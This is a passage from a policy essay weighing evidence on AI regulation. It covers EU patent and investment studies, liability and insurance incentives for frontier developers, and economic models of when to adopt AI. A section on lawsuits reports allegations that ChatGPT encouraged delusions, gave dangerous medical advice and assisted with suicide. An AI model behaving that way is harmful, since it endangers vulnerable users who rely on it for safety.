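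The GDPR came with no such program, so it is their cleanest test, and in that test the EU fell almost 25 percentage points behind the United States. Tomić and Dragičević reply that the missing patents were of low value. When they counted only patents with applicants from more than one country, or inventors from at least three, the EU's count grew by 70.9% and the United States' by 44.2%. But this filter measures international cooperation as much as quality, since a team from Germany, France and the Netherlands would pass it while an equally good team from three US states would not.

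The researchers also used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the EU's record before a law, and treated the later difference as the law's effect. For the GDPR, the best match was 70% United States and 30% Japan, and the EU's share of patents in privacy technology ended up 4.6 percentage points below that of the mix. To judge whether chance could explain this gap, they repeated the analysis as if each of the 11 other countries in turn had passed the law. The EU's result ranked third of 12, so they could not rule out chance. But with only 12 places in the ranking, even first place would have left a probability of about 8%, above the usual cutoff of 5%, so the method could not have produced a conventionally significant result for any of the three laws.

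### The 2% figure

Tomić and Dragičević used data on 33 countries over 19 years to estimate how much each of six factors contributed to the gap in research intensity (research and development spending as a share of GDP) between the EU and the United States. The gap grew from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, without a visible jump when any of the three laws arrived. They estimated that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap, a figure that defenders of regulation are likely to repeat.

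The 2% estimate uses the Product Market Regulation index of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, to measure strictness. The index covers general barriers to competition, such as licensing and state ownership. It was not designed to measure data protection or AI rules, so the estimate is almost no evidence about the effects of either. The estimate is also imprecise, with a range from −4.0% to +9.7%, although even the top of that range is small.

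Fragmented capital markets account for 51% of the gap, the mix of industries for 48%, public research spending for 34%, venture capital for 12% and market size for 8%. With regulation, they add up to about 155%, which the researchers attribute to overlap between the factors. Regulation may also affect the gap through the other five factors. If the GDPR reduced venture funding, as Jia and colleagues found, this method would attribute that loss to venture capital.

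The figure is still useful against the exaggerated claim that the general strictness of European rules is the main reason for the research gap. If it were, some sign of it should appear in data of this kind, and none does. Anu Bradford's emphasis on capital markets, which Abiri uses in his reply to the deregulators, fits these results better.

Patents are a poor guide to frontier AI because developers protect their most valuable work, such as model weights and training methods, mostly by keeping it secret. European AI patents grew faster than American ones in this study, yet Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) describes European businesses as relying overwhelmingly on American models. The study's evidence against a "brain drain" also has a weakness. In 2022, EU applicants held about 98 AI patents invented in the United States, while American applicants held about 77 invented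 in the EU. But the study assigned inventors by where they lived, so a French engineer who had moved to San Francisco counted as an American inventor. The EU's surplus had also fallen by more than half since 2018.

### What investors did when rules were announced

Share prices respond to regulation faster than patents do. An event study measures how much a company's share price moves in the days around a piece of news, beyond what the overall market's movement would predict. If the market rises by 1% and the shares of a company that normally moves in line with it rise by 3%, the news apparently raised the company's value by 2%.

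*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Chen, Wang and Zhou (2026), applied this method to April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for companies working on uses the Act classes as high-risk and those with experience of earlier compliance. Company size, foreign business in general and lobbying did not explain the effect. The researchers call this advantage "jurisdictional capital", meaning that experience with European regulators helps a company cope with a new European rule.

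A rule can therefore raise the value of companies that are well equipped to obey it, relative to other companies. That doesn't show that the proposal raised total value. Suppose the news affects 100 companies worth $1 billion each. Ten well-prepared companies gain 2%, and the other 90 lose 1%. The prepared companies beat the rest by three percentage points, but the combined value of all 100 falls by $700 million. The prepared companies could also have beaten the rest while losing value, as long as they lost less.

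Chen and colleagues also found that established companies expanding in AI earned a growing share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had weaker ties there. This suggests the established companies were winning customers from less prepared rivals, which is what critics mean when they say regulation entrenches incumbents. Defenders of regulation can answer that customers may have preferred suppliers they trusted to follow the law, and share prices can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

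The 2021 proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI such as hiring and lending, and did not include the duties for general-purpose models that were added later. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies then, so they had no share price to study. The result most plausibly means that Google and Microsoft, which have dealt with European regulators for decades, would adapt to a frontier rule more easily than a new developer of similar size.

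By contrast, another European law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, lowered some American companies' share prices. It requires companies to publish information on their environmental and social impact. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* is an event study of the American companies affected. Those with European subsidiaries lost value around the main steps toward the directive's passage, because investors saw them as riskier and demanded a higher return. Disclosure duties can therefore cost companies more than staff time. However, the directive reached far more companies than a frontier law does, and many of them had never reported on such matters, while the leading AI developers already published safety frameworks.

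Investors can also react before any rule exists. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) measures how much managers and analysts talked about AI on companies' conference calls. It separates the opportunity AI offers from uncertainty about its regulation, and links that uncertainty to higher expected returns. A higher expected return means investors pay less today for the same future profits. If a company will earn $100 million a year indefinitely, raising the return investors require from 8% to 8.5% cuts its value from $1.25 billion to about $1.18 billion.

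Deregulators can cite this result to oppose a constant stream of new bills, and defenders of oversight can cite it to support one settled law. It supports neither leaving the question open for years nor changing the rules often. A sudden ban, like the Italian one that Bertomeu and colleagues studied, is a more severe shock than either.

### Europe since the AI Act

More direct evidence on the AI Act is beginning to appear, though most of it concerns companies far from the frontier. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compared healthcare devices that use AI before and after the Act was announced. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The AI Act, one year on*, the study found no statistically significant and lasting change in patents, device approvals or venture funding over six years. The newspaper concludes that the figures do not yet show the exodus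 many feared. Because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, the study can rule out only a large reaction to the prospect of those duties.

Both sides can cite funding figures. Investment funds based in the EU put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025, 83.3% more than the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). The number of deals fell from 438 to 392, so the average deal roughly doubled, from about $8.5 million to $17 million. An analyst quoted there attributes the change to a maturing market with larger companies. A supporter of deregulation could reply that rules discouraging new companies would also reduce the number of deals. A single year's change, with no comparison group, is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

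Europe remains far behind in AI venture capital. *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports OECD figures that put worldwide venture investment in AI companies at $258.7 billion in 2025, with the whole EU receiving barely as much as the United Kingdom. This comparison is uncomfortable for defenders of the European approach because the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. But Britain's strength in venture capital is older than the Act, and the UK kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU.

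Most smaller developers seem to keep working without mentioning the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, including model descriptions, discussions and change logs. Only about 1,500, or 0.03%, mentioned the Act explicitly. Some developers wrote that it did not apply to them because theirs was not a general-purpose model, and others passed responsibility to whoever used their work. So few mentions could mean that the Act places little burden on these developers, or that many of them don't know whether it covers them. Mojica-Hanke asks for clearer guidance on the Act's scope, and for templates and automated checks on the platform, which would cost a small developer much less than a lawyer.

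## How liability rules change what developers do

Deregulators who want courts to apply existing law to AI rely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. They have good reasons to prefer it to a law on frontier AI, since it requires no filings, does not delay releases, and leaves the choice of safeguards to the people who know a model best. But it can replace oversight only if the prospect of paying makes developers careful enough.

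American courts mainly apply two liability rules. Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Economists consider a company careless when it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. In practice, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, courts mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. Both rules give a company a reason to prevent harm whenever prevention costs less than paying for the harm.

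### A developer that cannot pay in full

Suppose a developer's model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a $50 billion accident, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. The safeguard would avoid $50 million of expected harm a year (0.1% of $50 billion), so society should want the developer to buy it. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay the full $50 billion would save the same $50 million a year in expected damages, so it would buy the safeguard without a government order.

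A developer with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, because victims cannot collect more than it has. The safeguard would cut its expected losses by 0.1% of that, or $10 million, but costs $20 million, so the developer skips it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause.

A negligence rule gives the same developer a stronger incentive to buy the safeguard. If a court accepts that the safeguard amounts to reasonable care, a developer that buys it owes nothing even if the accident happens, so buying it removes the whole 0.2% risk of paying rather than half of it. The table shows what the $20 million safeguard saves developers of different sizes.

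| Developer's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $5 billion | $5 million | $10 million |

The safeguard pays for itself at $20 billion of assets under strict liability and at $10 billion under negligence. The figures in the negligence column hold only if courts never make mistakes. If a developer with $10 billion of assets sees a one-in-four chance that a court would find it negligent despite the safeguard, its saving falls to $17.5 million, less than the safeguard costs, and it skips the safeguard. Such doubt is realistic for frontier AI, where courts have few settled practices against which to judge a developer's conduct.

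Trout asked which developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI might raise the money from investors, or its investors might rush to sell.

Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, a figure from early 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the company took in more than eight times that sum. At the operating margin it reported for that quarter, it would still need almost three years to earn $20 billion, so it could probably pay that much only by drawing on reserves or investors. Trout considered xAI safer than other startups, partly because Elon Musk was so rich. His wealth is a weak guarantee, because shareholders do not normally have to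 pay a company's debts.

The $20 billion test also leaves out the worst accidents. Trout chose the figure because insurers could cover it, not because it is a likely size for an AI disaster. Even the largest technology companies might not be able to pay for a $1 trillion loss in full.

### When insurance makes developers more careful

An insurer can change the calculation by charging for the risk in advance. Suppose a law requires the $10 billion developer to carry $20 billion of insurance, which pays out before the developer's own money does. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, the yearly premium is $40 million without the safeguard and $20 million with it. The safeguard also saves the developer $10 million in expected losses of its own. The developer now buys the safeguard because it saves $30 million in total.

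The result depends on the insurer checking whether the safeguard is in place. If the premium stays at $40 million either way, the saving falls back to $10 million. Insurance can even make a careful company careless, an effect economists call moral hazard. A developer with $50 billion would buy the safeguard if it had no insurance. With $40 billion of cover from an insurer that never checks, only $10 billion of its own money is at risk, and it skips the safeguard.

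Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI products, though it did not fund his article. He asks when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard and finds examples of both outcomes. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on the findings. Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging findings about a breach, and some employment insurers coach companies mostly on how to avoid lawsuits.

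He concludes that insurers do most to reduce harm when:

- they cover a few large companies, which they can afford to inspect closely
- a single loss would be so large that they cannot wait for claims data to teach them
- they specialize in one industry, ideally as a mutual, an insurer that its customers own
- the law makes clear who has to pay, preferably under strict liability

Strict liability matters because insurers can cut their costs by winning lawsuits as well as by preventing accidents. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry also has a reason to keep that industry's safety standards low, because courts judge its customers against them.

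For frontier AI, Trout sees little need for compulsory insurance against small, frequent failures. Customers notice an unreliable model and leave, so a developer gains an advantage by fixing the failures. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage in a race for market share. As evidence that developers neglect these risks, he cites reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence fits his account, but it doesn't establish how much safety work would be enough.

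Trout proposes a narrow insurance requirement. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, against named catastrophes, for about $2 billion or more each. They could not satisfy the rule through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to challenge the parent's judgment. Trout contrasts this with a broad requirement of about $100 million covering many companies and many kinds of harm. Under the broad requirement, he expects insurers to exclude the catastrophes if the law lets them, and large developers to insure themselves.

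Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. He expects no ordinary insurer to cover much more than $500 million. He proposes that the government press developers to form a mutual insurer, with the threat of making insurers share the risk if they refuse.

At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, if anyone sold it at that rate. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in a little more than a day. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the premium would take 40% of it, twenty times the deliberately high compliance bill in the earlier example. Trout suggests scaling the required cover to a smaller developer's activity. Without such scaling, the objection that regulation entrenches large companies would be much stronger against compulsory insurance than against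 a disclosure law like SB 53.

Insurers would also be pricing a risk with almost no history. Trout finds that they cope fairly well with dangers they know about but cannot measure, such as a nuclear accident, but that dangers they had not imagined, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, have caught them unprepared. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened even though operators already had liability insurance. He admits that this supports the skeptics, although nobody can know how many accidents insurers' inspections had prevented.

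### Companies too important to fail

A developer may also expect the government to rescue it. Trout calls this charity hazard and says it arises only when a disaster is big enough for the government to step in and the industry is one the government cannot let collapse. He thinks the first condition holds until researchers can rule out the worst accidents, and that the second is becoming more likely because administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to security and growth. If the $10 billion developer expects the government to absorb half its loss, the safeguard is worth only $5 million to it.

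Even without a bailout, emergency services, relief for victims and generous government contracts would shift part of a disaster's cost to taxpayers. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such help was quite limited, though the companies did rely on public emergency crews. He adds that a disaster could instead provoke a harsh regulatory backlash, and that a developer expecting one would be less inclined to count on rescue. Insurance could reduce the problem by paying victims quickly, as private insurers stand ready to do after a nuclear accident in the United States.

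### What insurers are doing now

Insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability (CGL) policies. These policies cover claims such as injury, property damage and defamation, and the broadest exclusion removes coverage for all three when generative AI is the cause (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). By September the wording was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). In November, Lucas (2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*) described exclusions spreading to policies that cover professional mistakes.

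Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that ordinary insurance policies should still pay for many AI losses, such as a crash involving a self-driving car or discrimination by a hiring tool. Most insurers don't mention AI in their policies, which leaves room for disputes over claims, according to a think-tank report covered in Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026). Separate AI policies exist, but Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says most businesses have not bought one (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

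AI Central's *The coverage gap* attributes the retreat to the fact that many AI losses can occur at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in a widely used model that hit thousands of companies at once. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set its prices accordingly. If all 1,000 depend on the same model, the insurer may instead face a 1% chance of 1,000 claims in one year. The average number of claims is the same, but 1,000 in one year could bankrupt the insurer.

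These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A business without cover must bear the loss itself or persuade the developer to accept it by contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI have done for some copyright claims. The new AI policies that Trout reviewed covered only small and medium product failures. Ordinary policies almost always exclude nuclear harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they leave out much of what counts as catastrophic risk under the frontier laws. Insurers therefore do not yet supervise frontier developers on the risks those laws address.

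### Lawsuits and medical inventions

Liability can also destroy value. The most effective study for opponents of strict liability to cite is *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), which examined medical implants such as heart valves and artificial joints. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites it for a 35% fall in implant patenting after "a potential legal extension of product liability law". However, no new statute caused the fall. Galasso and Luo's 2019 draft, which puts the fall at 36%, begins its account with a bankruptcy.

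Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 it filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from them in total. It faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost more than $40 million.

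DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. A supplier can raise its price to cover a moderate legal risk, but if the expected legal cost is more than customers would pay for the material, it does better to leave the market, especially if it earns almost all its money elsewhere.

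Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits were concentrated. They estimated that after 1990 an average category of implant technology produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would have produced without the surge in legal risk. The gap opened in 1990 and widened as more suppliers left. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Patients' fear of implants should have hurt both groups, so it probably doesn't explain this relative fall.

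In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected suppliers from these suits unless they helped design or make the implant. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. The researchers estimated that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefits of greater safety.

The same thing could happen in AI if a small company built a medical assistant on a frontier model, harmed patients and went bankrupt. The patients might sue the developer, which could respond by barring medical uses. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this concern may arise. But unlike DuPont, which sold a general-purpose material and had no part in designing the implants, a developer can test its model for dangerous advice and change it. Implants also brought suppliers a negligible share of their revenue, whereas businesses that build on a model are among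 a developer's main customers. A developer would be more likely to abandon one risky specialty than all specialties.

The implant case supports assigning liability to the company that can prevent the harm. It also shows how judgment-proof firms can harm others in their industry, since patients pursued DuPont only after Vitek could not pay.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that liability can encourage invention. Medical device patenting fell in American states that limited what patients could win from doctors and hospitals. A draft of the paper put the drop at roughly 14% in states that capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely, and a cap weakens that demand. The effect was strongest in the fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim. Applied to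 AI, the finding suggests that a hospital liable for a chatbot's errors would pay more for a reliable model, giving developers a reason to build one.

Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020 to measure how lawsuits by patients affected the companies sued. During a major group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of the type at issue. Other companies selling that type also slowed down, but less. The researchers found no slowdown in other product types or in patenting, and new applications recovered once the suits ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were safer.

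Seven years would be a very long time in AI. Developers replace models within months, so a company could lose its position after even a temporary slowdown. However, the evidence does not support a general claim that liability stops invention. The damage was greatest when the legal risk fell on a supplier that earned almost nothing from the product.

### The suits against OpenAI and the proposed shields

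Courts are already hearing claims against developers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, an October 2026 article by Tech Policy Press, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young people and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

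The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, filed one of the first such lawsuits against OpenAI in August 2025. The company introduced parental controls the next month. It was also under pressure from the press and politicians, so the lawsuit alone may not explain the change. Still, the episode fits the deregulators' view that existing law can reach a developer quickly, without a new agency.

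These cases concern harm to individual users, which a large company can pay for and its customers can see. They offer little evidence about the catastrophes that the state frontier laws address. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that was not a Google customer, wants more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results described a nonexistent state lawsuit against it, according to AI Central. Google could easily pay that sum.

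Some legislators want to protect developers from suits like these. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would shield a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake while using its model. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limits, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. An early version of California's SB 813 offered legal protection to developers that passed an independent organization's review.

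Both proposals traded protection for disclosure or outside checks, as American law has done for medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law overrides state product liability claims against devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices fell after the ruling. A shield without such a condition would remove the threat of lawsuits without replacing it, so a developer that expected to pay nothing for an accident would have no legal reason to buy even a cheap safeguard.

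The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article by the newsletter Transformer. Such a clause would matter most when an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for. Under a negligence rule, the victim might have to show which precaution the developer should have taken, which could be very hard for behavior nobody foresaw. If courts read the clause as strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the model caused the harm.

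That would strengthen the incentive for developers that can pay damages, but it would not by itself help the victims of those that can't. It could also discourage developers from supplying agents to risky industries, just as polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Here, though, the duty would fall on a company with real control over the product.

### Whether courts can replace oversight

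In 1984 the legal economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about a risk than officials do, and when occasional lawsuits cost less than constant supervision. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or when they would often escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI developers know more than officials, and supervising them costs money even when nothing goes wrong, which favors liability. But the damage from the worst accidents could exceed a developer's assets, and victims may not be able to prove who caused it, which favors regulation.

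A developer that often escapes lawsuits may spend too little on safety, just as one that is short of money may. Suppose a company can easily pay for a $5 billion accident, and a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of one by half a percentage point. The safeguard saves the company $25 million in expected damages, so the company buys it. If victims could trace the accident to the model only half the time, the saving would fall to $12.5 million, and the company would skip the safeguard. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, for example, the victim may not know which model was involved or whether a person told it to attack.

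Disclosure rules can help provide evidence for liability claims. A published safety framework gives a court something to measure a developer's conduct against, and an incident report can show when the developer learned of a danger. Disclosure remains useful under strict liability, because the victim must still prove that the model caused the harm.

The medical device industry provides some evidence. Hospitals and manufacturers report injuries to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports in a searchable database. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency also ran a separate system, closed to the public, for about 100 types of device. Galasso and Luo used this difference to study lawsuits and found that public information substantially affected the likelihood of a suit. The likely explanation is that patients and their lawyers can bring a case more easily when they can see that others suffered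 the same injury.

California's incident reports are closer to the FDA's closed system than to its public one. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and, from 2027, provides for yearly summaries without company names. This protects trade secrets and keeps attackers from learning about weaknesses, but it also means the reports will rarely help a victim decide whether to sue.

Deregulators can answer that courts can get information by ordering companies to hand over documents, but this happens only after someone has sued. Lawsuits can also give companies a reason to hide problems or delay repairs. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the change might look like an admission that the original was defective. A duty to report incidents makes it harder for developers to keep quiet for legal reasons, though it does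 not force them to fix anything.

Trout also considers the worry that effective supervision by insurers could leave the government without expertise of its own. He answers that private and public supervision can support each other. For example, the American nuclear industry's own safety body inspects plants, and federal regulators can revoke the license of an operator that ignores it. Insurers promoted airbags and then lobbied for a law requiring them.

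Making incident reports public would help victims, but a developer that expects its report to appear in court will have lawyers draft it and will admit as little as the law allows. Regulators might then learn less about near misses. Since near misses injure nobody, and so give nobody a reason to sue, a state could keep those reports confidential and publish only reports of actual harm. Victims would get the evidence they need, and developers could still be frank about near misses.

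## Whether to regulate early or wait: the economic models

Deregulators argue that legislators, like courts, should act after harm has happened, and that rules should wait until the harm is proven. Whether this is sound advice depends on which mistakes a society can undo.

A rule that holds back a useful product deprives users of its benefits for as long as the rule lasts. Without a rule, a harmful product may spread so far that nobody can remove it. If legislators can easily repeal a rule but companies cannot easily withdraw a technology, it makes sense to give up some benefit now so that legislators can still decide later whether to allow the technology.

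The comparison can also favor faster deployment. Repealing a law does not create the startups it prevented, and approving a medicine later does not help patients who died waiting for it. Companies can switch off some AI systems quickly, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Italy. But Meta could not recall its LLaMA model after it leaked online in 2023.

Since 2023, economists have built models of this trade-off. They disagree mainly about how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

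### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, made the best-known case for slow adoption. They describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage from then on. The damage grows with the technology's productivity, because a more capable system can do more harm.

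Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. In their numerical example, the chance that one will ever come is 20% at first, about 8% after twenty quiet years and about 3% after forty. A planner acting for the whole society should switch a sector when

extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck

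Sectors pass this test in order of how much damage a disaster would do, from least to most. The best path therefore starts slowly and speeds up as fear of a disaster recedes.

The example assumes that a disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output, that half the affected sectors would be stuck, and that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives after twenty years on average. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table shows the share of sectors that should have switched, calculated with the model's formula, for two growth rates of the new technology.

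| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, after the first decades, a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes the technology more useful, but it also makes a disaster more damaging. When the future gains are enormous, postponing them by a few years loses relatively little, while getting stuck with a harmful technology would spoil all of them.

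This result depends on damage being large. Acemoglu and Lensman show that in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Gradual adoption is still best there, because waiting a little avoids temporary losses. Supporters of deregulation who think AI's harms will be modest can therefore accept the model and still reject the paradox.

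The 40- and 60-year figures are weak forecasts because they depend on the model's assumptions. In the slower-growth case, the new technology is only about 6% more productive than the old one after ten years, so waiting sacrifices very little output. It would be worth adopting sooner if it were much better from the start. The economists set the chance of disaster at 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms.

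Without regulation, companies switch to the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it could do. A government could correct this with a tax on using the technology. One example is a sector where a disaster would do damage worth four times the sector's output and companies would bear half of that. In the slower-growth case, the right tax starts at about 71% of the sector's output, high enough to work as a ban, and falls to about 12% by year 40.

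Setting such a tax for each sector requires knowledge that governments rarely have. A uniform tax is simpler, but it cannot get sectors to adopt the technology in the right order if the companies that endanger society most have the least to lose themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media platforms that profit from AI disinformation while democracy suffers. For such cases, they suggest the simpler policy of barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaving the others free to use it.

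Such a policy resembles the EU's rules for high-risk uses more than the American frontier laws, which impose no obligations on the sectors that adopt AI. It would also slow the spread of AI through ordinary businesses, where Levine and the CCIA expect most of the gains.

### Learning by use

The economist Joshua Gans accepts this reasoning but disputes one of its assumptions. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger over time, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of his article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess before people use AI. If harms appear only in use, people learn nothing about them during a pause,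 and faster adoption lets them discover the harms sooner as well as gain the benefits sooner.

His model has two periods. In each one, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability p, AI is harmful, and full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share x that adopted it in the first, so adoption by half the economy reveals the harm half the time. A discount factor δ makes the second period count slightly less than the first.

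When the planner adopts fully in the second period unless harm has come to light, the value of starting with a share x is

V(x) = x(b − pd) + δ[(1 − px)b − p(1 − x)d − px · x(d − b)]

The first term is the expected gain in the first period. The brackets contain the second period's benefit, followed by the damage if AI is harmful and nobody has noticed. The last term applies only if adoption is irreversible. Harm is discovered with probability px, and the share x that has already adopted AI must then keep losing d − b.

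Suppose that b is 1, d is 3, δ is 0.9 and the chance of harm is 30%. If adoption is reversible, the formula reduces to 0.09 + 0.64x. Value rises with early adoption, x, so society should adopt fully at once, for a value of 0.73. Waiting until the second period and then adopting without learning anything is worth 0.09.

If adoption is irreversible, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x². Doubling early adoption doubles both the chance of discovering harm and the share that is stuck at that point, so the expected loss quadruples. The best initial adoption level is about 59%, which gives a value of 0.28.

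Suppose instead that laboratory tests are certain to reveal any harm by the second period. If adoption is irreversible, society should wait and adopt in the second period only if AI proves safe. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, compared with 0.19 for adopting fully right away.

At a 40% chance of harm, the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit, so adopting AI has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. Reversible adoption is still worth starting because the first period shows whether to continue, which brings the total expected value to −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34. Irreversible adoption is not worth starting, since even the best partial start has a negative expected value.

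| Chance of harm | How harm comes to light | Can adoption be reversed? | Best first-period adoption | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | In use | Yes | 100% | 0.73 |
| 30% | In use | No | 59% | 0.28 |
| 30% | In the laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0.73 |
| 30% | In the laboratory | No | None | 0.63 |
| 40% | In use | Yes | 100% | 0.34 |
| 40% | In use | No | None | 0 |
| 40% | In the laboratory | Either | None | 0.54 |

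With these values, if harm can be discovered only through use, reversible adoption is worth starting when the chance of harm is below about 49%, and irreversible adoption when it is below about 37%. Some formulas in Gans's 2024 draft give different answers because they do not follow from the draft's own payoffs. One has a minus sign where a plus belongs, which makes reversible adoption appear worthwhile up to a 90% chance of harm, where its true value is −1.61. The error does not affect his main point.

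Waiting for laboratory tests can be worthwhile even if the tests often miss real harms. If the chance of harm is 30% and adoption is irreversible, waiting is better than learning by use as long as the tests would catch a real harm more than about 35% of the time. Whether tests can do that depends on the kind of harm. Developers can test before release whether a model helps with weapons or finds software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos model after finding such abilities. Laboratory tests cannot, however, show how chatbots will affect schools.

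Learning by use also requires detecting harm. Gans assumes that full adoption always exposes a harmful technology. If it did so only half the time, the value of reversible adoption would fall from 0.73 to 0.46 at a 30% chance of harm. At a 40% chance of harm, it would fall from 0.34 to −0.02, and adoption would no longer be worth starting. The argument for moving fast therefore also supports the incident reports that the state laws require, provided that officials read them and can act on them.

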